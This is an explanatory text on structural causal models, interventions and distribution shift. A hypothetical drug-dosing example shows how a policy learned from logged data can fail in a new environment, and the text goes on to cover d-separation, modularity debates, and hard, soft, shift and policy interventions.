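# Structural causal models for interventions, changing environments and worst-case policy performance

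## Why a policy learned from data can fail in a changed environment

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes and random noise. With such a model, researchers can alter one mechanism, leave the others as they are, and work out how the altered system would behave. They use these models to predict the effects of actions, such as prescribing a drug. They also use them to study how a decision rule built from past data may work well where the data came from but badly somewhere else because some mechanism is different there.

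### Decisions, rewards and logged data

In the simplest setting, the contextual bandit, a system observes some facts about a case (the covariates, or context), picks one action from a list, and receives a numerical reward. In an online advertising example from *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), the covariate is the user's location, the action is the advertisement shown, and the reward is the payment. Another example is a clinic that reads a patient's chart, chooses a dose and later records how the patient did. An action has no effect on later cases, so today's dose doesn't change which patients come in tomorrow. The system sees only the reward of the action it took. If it has always taken the same action, it therefore has almost no basis for preferring that action to the others, as *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) points out.

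Prediction is a special case in which the action is a guess at some quantity and the reward is minus the error. It is easier than the general case because, once the true value is known, anyone can compute the reward every other guess would have received.

Rewards vary from case to case, so comparing decision rules means comparing their average rewards. A probability distribution gives the probability of each value a variable can take, or of each combination of values when there are several variables. A conditional distribution gives these probabilities for cases that share a known feature, for instance the distribution of blood pressure among patients over seventy. The expectation of a numerical variable is its average under a distribution, with each value weighted by its probability.

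A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each observed situation. It may always choose the same dose for the same patient chart, or it may randomise. Its policy value, V(π), is the expected reward from following the policy, averaged over the cases that occur, any randomness in the policy, and any remaining randomness in the reward.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of learning a policy with a high value. In online learning, the system tries out policies in the world and observes the results. In off-policy learning, it works from offline data, a log of what some earlier policy did. Medicine often has to rely on such a log because no one may freely experiment with doses. Each record holds the covariates, the action, the reward and, ideally, the probability with which the earlier policy chose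 that action. One way to evaluate a new policy from the log is to estimate the average reward for each combination of covariates and action, then use those estimates in place of the unobserved rewards.

This works only under certain conditions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists unconfoundedness as one of them. Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same recorded covariates, the choice of action is independent of how they would have responded to each action. Doctors would violate this condition if they gave the high dose to patients who looked robust but never recorded that the patients looked robust.

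### The same-distribution assumption

Even a log that meets all these conditions describes only the place and time it came from. The usual theory assumes that the training data and the cases met in deployment come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a policy that does well on a large enough log will do about as well in deployment, and testing it on a held-out part of the log gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the assumption to an exam that covers only the kinds of problem the class has already worked through.

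A model trained at one hospital may perform worse at another because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment, and habits of treatment and record-keeping. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 included a test at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The usual measure of performance was the probability that the system ranks a patient who later deteriorates as higher risk than one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the new hospitals, this probability fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The largest fall was 0.391. In about one study in twenty, it rose by more than 0.05.

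These averages are rough evidence. Two public American datasets appear in 83% of the externally tested studies, and performance can drop because a system relied on quirks of its original patients or simply because the new patients are more or less sick. Still, the averages show that testing a system where it was developed is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere. They also cover only prediction, where an error has no effect until somebody acts on it.

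### A dosing rule that turns harmful

A hypothetical drug comes in a low and a high dose. Carriers of a genetic variant that no hospital measures clear the drug quickly and need the high dose. Everyone else needs the low dose. Carriers make up 60% of patients everywhere. The right dose earns a reward of 1 and the wrong dose earns 0.

The hospitals do measure a marker. It has no effect on how the drug works, but in the hospitals that supplied the training data it is closely associated with the variant, with 90% of carriers and only 10% of non-carriers testing positive. Suppose also that doctors there chose doses by tossing a coin, so that the log satisfies unconfoundedness. Among marker-positive patients, 93% of those who received the high dose did well. Among marker-negative patients, 86% of those who received the low dose did well. Any sensible learning method will learn to give the high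 dose to marker-positive patients and the low dose to marker-negative patients. This policy has a value of 0.9.

Now take the policy to hospitals in another region, where the marker tracks the variant in the opposite direction.

| | Training hospitals | Hospitals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who test positive | 90% | 10% |
| Non-carriers who test positive | 10% | 90% |
| Share of carriers among patients who test positive | 93% | 14% |
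| Value of the policy that follows the marker | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of giving everyone the high dose | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy now gives nine patients in ten the wrong dose. Ignoring the marker or choosing the dose by coin toss would have been far better. The training log contained no sign that this would happen. A million more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, and a test on held-out patients would have given the same score of 0.9.

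The story is a verbal version of the running example in *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021), which is a small model with equations. In that model too, the link between an observed covariate and an unobserved one changes sign between training and test, and the policy learned in training does harm.

A directed graph helps to locate the fault. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write that an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take different values should affect the likelihood of B when everything else stays constant. The variables with arrows into B are B's parents. In the dosing example, arrows run from the variant to the marker, from the variant to the patient's response, and from the dose to the response.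 A policy that uses the marker adds an arrow from the marker to the dose. The parents of the response are the variant and the dose. The marker is not a parent of the response and predicts it only because the variant causes both.

An unobserved variable like this one, which influences both an observed variable and the outcome or reward, is a hidden confounder. The term more often refers to a hidden influence on the action and the reward, such as the doctors' unwritten impressions of who looked robust. The coin tosses ruled that out, so the log gave correct estimates of what each dose does for marker-positive and marker-negative patients in the training hospitals. Those estimates did not hold in the other region. Each dose has the same effect on carriers and non-carriers in both regions, and only the variant's effect on the marker differs. If the hospitals had measured the variant itself, a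 policy based on it would have scored 1 in both regions, regardless of how the variant affected the marker.

A complete reversal is an extreme case, chosen to make the arithmetic plain, but the conditions behind it are ordinary. Genetic studies routinely pick up markers that do not affect a trait themselves but tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that does. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* describes how the apparent effect of such a marker can shift when the pattern of joint inheritance differs between people. Real dosing rules have also failed in new populations, though less dramatically. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022) describes a trial of the blood thinner warfarin in which African American patients whose doses came from a genetic algorithm built mostly on White patients spent 35.2%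 of the time in the safe range, against 43.5% for those on clinically guided doses. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed attribute this to differences in how common the relevant variants are, which is a different change from a reversed marker.

### Why "any environment" is an empty demand

For now, an environment is any place or period with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a season or a country. Requiring a policy to perform well in any environment at all does not help with the problem in the dosing story, because the requirement rules out no environments and so gives no reason to prefer one use of the data to another.

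If the new environment could be any hospital where one of the two doses is right for each patient, no policy has a better guarantee than tossing a coin for each patient. For each marker reading, any policy gives at least one of the doses with probability one half or less. In a hospital where that dose is the right one for every patient with that reading, the policy's value cannot exceed 0.5. The coin earns exactly 0.5 in all of these hospitals. This conclusion doesn't depend on the data in the log. If hospitals where both doses are wrong are also possible, even the guarantee of 0.5 disappears.

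Prediction has the same problem. Aaronson and colleagues describe a neural network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. Two rules fit the training images perfectly. One is to report the animal shown, and the other is to report that animal if the pixel is red and the opposite animal if it is yellow. The rules give opposite answers on every image with a yellow pixel, but no amount of data with red pixels can separate them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this puzzle in 1946 with the invented colour "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue.

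People dismiss the second rule because they already believe that a corner pixel has no bearing on what animal is in the picture. Aaronson and colleagues turn part of that belief into a theorem. If the true rule depends on only a few features, and the training and test distributions agree on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, then the learned rule carries over, however much the other features change. But the theorem also assumes that the true rule from features to labels is the same in both places, and in the dosing story the relation between the marker and the right dose reversed. An assumption about change protects a policy only against the kind of change it describes. Earlier impossibility results, which Aaronson and colleagues cite, show that some relation between the training and test distributions is necessary. Saengkyongam and colleagues make the corresponding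 point for policies, that when some environments are unobserved, nobody can find the policy with the best worst-case performance without further assumptions.

It is also not enough to report that the distribution has changed, because the repair can depend on which local mechanism changed. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it comes from a distribution other than the one in training, but *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this label does not specify the mechanism. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators first try the standard correction of giving more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings,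 and the solution is to calibrate the measurements. Calibration would not help in the dosing story, because the marker readings there are accurate.

Choosing a policy that will work in other environments requires answering three questions in order. The first is which mechanisms of the system may differ between environments and which stay fixed. The second is which of those changes matter, since a marker that loses some of its accuracy calls for less caution than one that may reverse. The third is how to score a policy across the remaining environments, because the average and the worst case can favor different policies. If nine hospitals in ten resemble the training hospitals and the marker is reversed in the tenth, the policy that follows the marker has an average value of 0.82, compared with 0.6 for giving everyone the high dose. In the tenth hospital, however, following the marker has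 a value of only 0.1, while the high dose still has a value of 0.6.

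## How a structural causal model represents mechanisms

In the dosing story, the harm came from a change in the relation between the genetic variant and the marker. A graph can show where such a change happens, but working out its consequences requires an equation for each variable.

### Assignments, noise and the graph

A structural causal model (SCM) has one assignment for each variable,

Xⱼ := fⱼ(paⱼ, Nⱼ),

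and a probability distribution for the noise terms. Here paⱼ stands for the parents of Xⱼ, and Nⱼ stands for everything else that affects it. The function and its noise together form the mechanism of Xⱼ. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := gives the direction: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so turning an assignment round, as one may do with an ordinary equation, changes its meaning.

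The training hospitals of the dosing story need four assignments:

- Variant := 1 (carrier) with probability 0.6, otherwise 0
- Marker := the value of Variant with probability 0.9, otherwise the opposite value
- Dose := 1 (high) or 0 (low), by the toss of a fair coin
- Response := 1 if Dose equals Variant, otherwise 0

The first three each have their own noise, and the fourth has none. Bareinboim and colleagues describe how such a list yields a joint distribution. Each setting of all the noises determines the value of every variable, computed in order with causes before effects. The probability of any outcome is the total probability of the noise settings that lead to it. Carriers who test positive make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all patients, and non-carriers who test positive make up 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Dividing 0.54 by their sum, 0.58, gives the 93% share of carriers among marker-positive patients.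 For the other region, only the second line changes, with 0.1 in place of 0.9.

The assignments determine the graph, which has an arrow into Xⱼ from each variable that fⱼ uses. The graph contains less information than the equations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame of a gas grill equals the gas level times the igniter setting (1 if pressed, 0 if not). The graph has arrows from both causes to the flame but doesn't show that the equation multiplies them. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes, since an added variable may lie between the cause and its effect.

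Definitions differ in how they treat hidden confounders. Bareinboim and colleagues let two mechanisms share an unobserved noise variable and mark this in the graph with a two-headed arrow. Saengkyongam and colleagues give the hidden variable its own assignment, which keeps the noises independent. The dosing equations use the second approach for the variant.

### From the equations to independence

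Suppose that the graph has no cycles, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The variables then have an order in which causes come before effects. By the ordinary rules of probability, any joint distribution is a product in which each variable appears conditional on all the earlier ones:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

In an SCM most of these conditions are redundant. The earlier variables depend only on earlier noises, and Nⱼ is independent of those. Once the parents of Xⱼ have known values, the only remaining source of variation in Xⱼ is Nⱼ, about which the other earlier variables carry no information. Each factor therefore shrinks to p(xⱼ | paⱼ), and

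p(x₁, …, x_d) = the product over j of p(xⱼ | paⱼ).

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution along the graph, with one conditional distribution per mechanism.

The factorisation also lets us read independences directly from the graph. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Three consecutive variables on a path form one of three patterns, all of which occur in the dosing story.

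In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C only through B. Under the marker-based policy, the variant influences the marker and the marker determines the dose. The dose is therefore related to the variant, but among patients with the same marker reading, it provides no further information about who carries the variant.

In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause. The variant produces the marker, and the variant and the dose together produce the response. Among carriers who received the same dose, the marker and the response are independent.

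In a collider, A → B ← C, selecting on B has the opposite effect and can create an association between A and C even if they are independent in the whole population. Here, the dose and the variant both affect the response. A coin flip decided the dose in the training log, so the dose is independent of the variant, and 60% of the patients on the high dose are carriers, as in the whole population. But among patients who did well, the dose and the variant are perfectly associated, because everyone on the high dose is a carrier and nobody on the low dose is.

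The general rule, d-separation, combines these cases. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no direct or indirect effects in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, which implies that they are independent given S. This implication, called the Markov condition, holds in every SCM without cycles. Variables can also be independent without being d-separated. If a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly as much through another, the drug and blood pressure are uncorrelated even though arrows connect them. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that such coincidences don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

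### The running example

The model by Saengkyongam and colleagues that the dosing story put into words has two observed covariates, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden confounder, U. With convenient values for two of its coefficients, its assignments are:

- U := Nᵤ
- X₁ := γₑU + N₁
- X₂ := αₑ + N₂
- A := 0 or 1, chosen by the policy from X₁ and X₂
- R := X₂ + U + Nᵣ if A = 0, and −X₂ − U + Nᵣ if A = 1

All the noises are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and any randomness in the policy is independent of them. The subscript e labels the environment. γₑ sets the strength and direction of U's effect on X₁, and αₑ sets the mean of X₂. Every other part of the model is the same in all environments. The best action is 0 when X₂ + U is positive and 1 when it is negative, but U is not available to the policy.

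The joint distribution factorises as p(u) · pₑ(x₁ | u) · pₑ(x₂) · π(a | x₁, x₂) · p(r | x₂, u, a). The factors pₑ(x₁ | u) and pₑ(x₂) vary with the environment, and π(a | x₁, x₂) is the policy.

X₁ helps to predict the reward even though no arrow runs from X₁ to R. U is unobserved, so the fork X₁ ← U → R stays open even among cases with the same X₂ and the same action. The standard formula for normal variables gives γₑx₁/(γₑ² + 1) as the average of U among cases with X₁ = x₁. The expected reward of action 0 is therefore x₂ + x₁/2 when γₑ = 1 and x₂ − x₁/2 when γₑ = −1. The expected reward of action 1 is the negative of this in each case.

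Working through the equations for a single case shows how changing one mechanism affects the rest. Let αₑ = 0, and let the noise terms be Nᵤ = 1.2, N₁ = −0.4, N₂ = 0.3 and Nᵣ = −0.5. The policy takes action 0 whenever x₂ + x₁/2 is positive, which is the best available rule when γₑ = 1.

| | γₑ = 1 | γₑ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| X₁ | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| X₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ + x₁/2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
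| Action | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The equation for the reward is the same in both columns. The changed sign in the equation for X₁ causes the policy to choose an action that lowers the reward.

Saengkyongam and colleagues add the environment to the graph as a square node, e, with arrows into X₁ and X₂. This makes X₁ a collider on the path e → X₁ ← U → R. Among cases with the same X₁, the reward therefore depends on the environment, as the two formulas for the expected reward show.

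### Two models with one distribution

An SCM contains information that its joint distribution lacks. In the first of two models, X causes Y:

- X := N, with variance 1
- Y := 0.6X + M, where M has variance 0.64

In the second, Y causes X:

- Y := M, with variance 1
- X := 0.6Y + N, where N has variance 0.64

All the noise terms are normal with mean 0. In the first model, the variance of Y is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.6. The second model swaps the roles of X and Y and gives the same variances and covariance. Means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. In both models, the average Y among cases observed with X = 2 is 1.2.

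Suppose we set X to 2 by replacing its assignment with X := 2 and leaving the other assignment unchanged. The average of Y becomes 1.2 in the first model, where Y depends on X, and stays at 0 in the second, where it does not. No amount of passive observation can show which prediction is correct. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) describe this in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* as an old problem of linear models with normal noise. Bühlmann (2018) notes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that further assumptions, such as non-normal noise or a nonlinear relation, can sometimes determine the causal direction, as can data from enough different environments.

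Two sets of equations can also have the same solutions without any arrow changing direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from Y := aX + N and Z := bX + cY + M. Substituting the first into the second gives Z := (b + ac)X + (cN + M). The new system has the same solution for X, Y and Z, but setting Y no longer affects Z. The new noise for Z contains N, which is also the noise for Y, so requiring independent noises excludes the new system unless the modeller adds a hidden confounder of Y and Z.

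### Causal Bayesian networks and potential outcomes

A causal Bayesian network consists of a graph, a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, whose product is the joint distribution, and the rule that setting a variable replaces only that variable's conditional distribution. This is enough to predict how a population will respond to an intervention, but the network has no functions or noise terms, so it cannot be used to determine what would have happened to a particular member of that population.

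In a trial where a coin flip assigns each patient to a drug or a placebo, half of each group recovers and the other half dies. In one SCM of this trial, the drug has no effect and a second coin flip determines who recovers. In another, half the patients recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. Both SCMs have the same network, with a recovery probability of one half under either treatment. But if a patient took the drug and died, the first SCM implies that they would have died without it too, while the second implies that they would have lived.

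The potential-outcomes approach starts with the outcomes a patient would have under each treatment, of which anyone can observe at most one. Jerzy Neyman introduced this approach for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. With an SCM, one instead computes these outcomes by keeping the patient's noise values, replacing the assignment for the treatment, and solving the model again.

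Bareinboim and colleagues model a clinic where the only background factor is age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, for one choice of the model's free parameter, they recover if their age is below 0.2. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. In the clinic's records, 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. Yet 40% of the whole population would recover under treatment 0 and only 20% under treatment 1. A patient aged 0.3, who received treatment 1 and stayed ill, would have recovered on treatment 0.

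A policy's expected reward is an average over the population, so evaluating it requires no claims about individual patients. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore use their SCM only as a flexible way to describe how the distribution changes with the policy and the environment. A causal Bayesian network that included U would also work, but potential outcomes for the action alone would not, because they do not specify the mechanism that generates X₁, which is the one that changes.

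### Modularity as a premise

All these calculations replaced one assignment and kept the rest. This relies on the assumption that each mechanism can be changed without changing the others, which is called modularity, or autonomy.

The factorisation alone cannot justify this assumption, because a distribution can also be factorised against the causal direction. In the model where X causes Y, suppose a change in the mechanism of X raises the variance of X from 1 to 4. The average of Y for a given x remains 0.6x, but the average of X for a given y changes from 0.6y to about 1.15y, because the covariance is now 2.4 and the variance of Y is 2.08. The change therefore alters both p(y) and p(x | y), but only p(x) in the causal factorisation p(x)p(y | x).

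The idea comes from econometrics. Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing in 1943 that the relation between an effect and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. Haavelmo also read economic equations as claims about hypothetical experiments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* records that the computer scientist Judea Pearl acknowledges this tradition as a source. Pearl turned the idea into a general method, in which every equation represents a distinct mechanism and setting a variable means removing it from the influence of its old mechanism without disturbing the others.

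Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that all causal systems are modular in this way, and uses a toaster as an example. When the toast is done, a catch releases a lever, which pushes up the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing can move the rack independently of the lever while the toaster is intact. Cartwright does not count the bolts as a separate cause of the rack's movement, because they are part of the design that gives the toaster its causal laws. Another of her examples is a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a seal that nobody can open without affecting every part at once. Someone who believes that all causal systems are modular would have to say either that nobody can build such a device or that its parts do not cause one another to move.

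Cartwright directs this argument against one version of modularity, in which every effect has its own cause that can set it to any value. The independent noise terms in an SCM are roughly such causes. She sets aside Pearl's version, in which a similar system could exist with just one law changed, though she sees no reason to assume that such a system is always possible.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued that two effects of one cause will still differ in some of the background conditions they need and in the disturbances that can affect them. Cartwright replies that a disturbance usually breaks the connection between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires an influence that adds to the cause. Hausman and Woodward (1999) give a different defence of the framework in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. The causal Markov condition states that a variable is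 independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. They argue that this condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, so nobody can hold that view and reject the condition. Cartwright attacked the argument in 2002. Hausman and Woodward (2004) reply in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, where they concede that her comments expose gaps and rebuild the central argument. They also doubt her claim that the condition typically fails when a cause produces an effect and a by-product by chance. Cartwright (2007) objects in *From metaphysics to method* that their premise is about which tests show a relation to be causal, not about manipulation, and that the proof is invalid in any case.

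This defence concerns what people give up if they abandon the Markov condition. It does not show that the toaster's rack can be moved alone. Modularity is therefore best treated as a claim about a particular system, and that claim may be false. A policy that has to work in several environments also needs less than universal modularity. In the dosing example, the link between variant and marker must be able to differ between regions while the drug's effect on carriers stays the same. Whether it can is a question for geneticists and pharmacologists. Where two parts can move only together, a modeller can treat them as a single mechanism with two outputs, but the model then cannot be used to predict what would happen if the lever moved and the rack stayed still.

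### What cycles change

Some systems have feedback, as when the price of a product affects how much people buy and the amount they buy affects the price. The graph then contains a cycle, and no order places every cause before its effects. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) show in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* that a model without such an order can have infinitely many solutions or none. The assignments X₁ := X₂ and X₂ := X₁ have infinitely many, because X₁ and X₂ can be any random variable as long as they are equal. If the first assignment is changed to X₁ := X₂ + 1, there is no solution. A cyclic model with exactly one solution may no longer have exactly one after an intervention.

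The d-separation rule can fail as well, and a stricter criterion, σ-separation, replaces it under suitable conditions. Bongers and colleagues identify a class of "simple" SCMs, in which the equations for every subset of the variables have a unique solution given the rest. These models can contain cycles and still have well-defined distributions before and after every intervention that sets variables to fixed values. Often a cycle comes only from how the system is described. For example, today's price affects tomorrow's purchases, which affect the price the day after, so a model with separate price and purchase variables for each day has no cycle.

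## Interventions and the kinds of change they describe

Altering a modular system has an exact meaning. An intervention on a structural causal model (SCM) replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. The result is a second SCM with its own joint distribution. In the dosing example, moving from the training hospitals to the other region amounts to an intervention on the marker. Ordering every doctor to prescribe the high dose would be an intervention on the dose.

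### Setting a value and observing it

The simplest intervention replaces the assignment of X with a constant, X := x. The usual notation is do(X = x). Its effect follows from the factorisation along the graph, which has one factor per mechanism. The factors of the untouched variables stay the same, while the factor for X becomes 1 at the value x and 0 at every other value. This gives the truncated factorisation:

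p(v₁, …, v_d | do(X = x)) = the product of p(vⱼ | paⱼ) over all variables except X, if the values v₁, …, v_d include X = x, and 0 otherwise.

The same formula holds when X is a set of variables.

Conditioning on an observation is a different calculation. It keeps the factor for X and divides the whole product by the probability that X = x. Suppose the doctors in the dosing story had not tossed coins but had guessed who carried the variant, from impressions they never wrote down, and had guessed correctly for 80% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers:

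- Variant := 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0
- Dose := the value of Variant with probability 0.8, otherwise the opposite value
- Response := 1 if Dose equals Variant, otherwise 0

Carriers on the high dose make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of all patients, and non-carriers on the high dose make up 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Only carriers do well on the high dose, so P(Response = 1 | Dose = 1) = 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. For the intervention, the truncated factorisation drops the factor for the dose and averages over the variant's distribution in the whole population, which gives P(Response = 1 | do(Dose = 1)) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. For the low dose, the conditional probability is about 0.73 and the interventional probability is 0.4.

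Each dose looks better in the records than it would if every patient received it, because the doctors mostly gave it to the patients who needed it. When the dose is chosen by coin flip, it is independent of the variant, and the two calculations give the same result. A randomised trial can therefore measure the effect of setting a treatment by observing who recovers.

### Hard, soft and shift interventions

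A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. In the notation of *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), it replaces the assignment with

Xⱼ := Zⱼ,

where Zⱼ is either a constant or a random value. The graph loses every arrow into Xⱼ. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives the example of a perfect gene knockout, after which the gene's activity no longer depends on the genes that used to regulate it.

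A soft intervention changes the mechanism but lets the parents keep their influence:

Xⱼ := f̃ⱼ(paⱼ, Ñⱼ),

with a new function, a new noise term or both. The matching example from biology is gene silencing, which alters the gene's activity without disconnecting it from its regulators. In the running example, changing γₑ from 1 to −1 is a soft intervention on X₁, because U still affects X₁ but in the opposite direction.

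Authors disagree on how hard and soft interventions relate. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) treats them as separate categories, neither more general than the other. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) let a soft intervention give a variable a new set of parents, as long as this creates no cycle. A hard intervention is then a soft one that leaves the variable with no parents. Readers therefore have to check which definition a theorem about "all soft interventions" uses.

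A shift intervention adds a quantity to whatever the old mechanism produces:

Xⱼ := fⱼ(paⱼ, Nⱼ) + c.

*Causal Structure Learning* describes a substance that multiplies the concentration of a messenger RNA in a cell by a fixed factor. Because multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, the substance shifts the log-concentration by a constant. In the running example, a change in αₑ shifts X₂.

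The noise can also change in spread. If it enters additively, the new assignment is

Xⱼ := fⱼ(paⱼ) + aNⱼ,

which multiplies the noise variance by a². *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) treats this scaling, together with shifts of the noise, as one family of "noise interventions". The function stays the same, but the consequences for a decision can be large. Take the running example with γₑ = 1 and suppose that a worse instrument triples the noise in X₁, raising its variance from 1 to 9. The average of U among cases with X₁ = x₁ falls from x₁/2 to x₁/10. The expected reward of action 0 is then x₂ + x₁/10, and a policy that still relies on x₂ + x₁/2 gives X₁ five times the weight it deserves.

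### Interventions that need no knowledge of the graph

For some soft interventions, we need to know the causal direction to tell whether the change is possible. The previous section compared two models with the same distribution, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Replacing the mechanism of Y with Y := 0.9X + M strengthens an existing effect in the first model. In the second, X already depends on Y, so the replacement would create a cycle, and the altered model might have no well-defined distribution.

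Richens and Everitt avoid this problem because they want to know whether an agent's behaviour reveals the graph, and a set of tasks that presupposed the graph would beg the question. They restrict themselves to local interventions, which apply a map f to the value of a variable without reference to any other variable in the model. They write this as do(V = f(v)), and its effect on the conditional distribution is

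p(v | pa; do(V = f(v))) = the sum of p(v′ | pa) over all values v′ with f(v′) = v.

A constant map gives a hard intervention, and the map v ↦ v + c gives a shift. Adding 1 to Y is meaningful in both of the models above, but X stays the same on average in the first and rises by 0.6 in the second. For a variable with two values, the map can swap them. If the marker readings in the dosing story are swapped, 10% of carriers test positive, which is the proportion who tested negative before. The reversal between the two regions is therefore a local intervention.

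Not every soft intervention has this form. In the running example, the map x₁ ↦ −x₁ has the same effect on the distribution as changing γₑ from 1 to −1, because the noise is symmetric. But no map can reproduce a change of γₑ from 1 to 2 with the noise unchanged. That change makes X₁ more informative about U, and processing X₁ without using U cannot add information about U.

Local interventions can also occur at random. A mixture of interventions applies intervention σᵢ with probability pᵢ, so that

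p(v | σ*) = Σᵢ pᵢ p(v | σᵢ).

Adding normal noise to a variable is a mixture of shifts, one for each amount the noise might add. If a laboratory reverses the marker readings of a randomly chosen fraction q of patients, the marker agrees with the variant with probability 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q. At q = 0.5 the marker gives no information about the variant, and the policy of following it has a value of 0.5, below the 0.6 from giving everyone the high dose.

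### Policy and environment as two arguments

A policy is a mechanism too, since it produces the action from the observed covariates and, if the policy randomises, some noise. Bareinboim and colleagues define a policy intervention, do(π), as the replacement of whatever used to determine the action by the decision rule π. Setting the action to a constant is the special case in which π ignores the covariates. Saengkyongam and colleagues put both kinds of change into one model, S(π, e):

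- U := sₑ(X, U, Nᵤ)
- X := hₑ(X, U, Nₓ)
- A := g_π(X, Nₐ)
- R := f(X, U, A, Nᵣ)

Here X and U are lists of variables, and each appears on its own right-hand side because one variable in a list may depend on another, without cycles. The environment e affects only the first two lines, and the policy π affects only the third. The fourth line has neither subscript because we assume that the reward responds to the same inputs in the same way everywhere. The joint distribution therefore factors into pₑ(u, x) · π(a | x) · p(r | x, u, a).

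The decision maker knows the policy's factor for both the old and the new policy, and so can use the log from an environment to evaluate a new policy in that same environment. In the coin-toss log of the dosing story, each dose had probability 0.5, and the policy that follows the marker gives the matching dose with probability 1. Records with the matching dose therefore count double and the others count zero. Half the records match and 90% of those patients did well, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9, the correct value. Evaluating the policy in another region this way would require that region's pₑ(u, x), which the log does not contain.

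Replacing a policy can also remove information that the old one used. The doctors who guessed the variant chose the right dose for 80% of patients and gave the high dose to 56% of all patients. A system that gives the high dose to a random 56% has a value of only 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.4, or about 0.51. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar case to warn against cloning the behaviour of experts who can see things the system cannot.

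### Removing or preserving confounding

When a hidden confounder affects an observed variable, an intervention on that variable may or may not break the connection. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, turn this into two definitions, on which their theorems about worst-case prediction error rely. They consider the prediction of a response Y from covariates X, with a hidden confounder H. Without the observed outside causes of X that they also allow, the model is

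X := h(H, Nₓ), Y := f(X) + k(H, N_Y).

An intervention on X is confounding-removing if X and H are independent after it in every model in the class under consideration. It is confounding-preserving if the new assignment has the form X := φ(h(H, Nₓ), I), where I is noise independent of everything else. H can then influence the new X only through h(H, Nₓ), the value that the old mechanism would have produced.

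As a numerical example, let X := H + Nₓ and Y := X + H + N_Y, where H and all the noise terms are standard normal.

| New assignment for X | Removing? | Preserving? | Average of Y when X = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.5x |
| H + Nₓ + 2 | No | Yes | 1.5x − 1 |
| I (fresh noise) | Yes | Yes | x |
| Nₓ (the old noise without H) | Yes | No | x |
| 3H | No | No | 1.33x |

The shift leaves X as informative about H as before, so the line moves but its slope stays at 1.5. Fresh noise removes the association between X and H, leaving only the effect of X on Y. Fresh noise also satisfies the second definition, because φ need not depend on its first argument, so both labels can apply to the same intervention.

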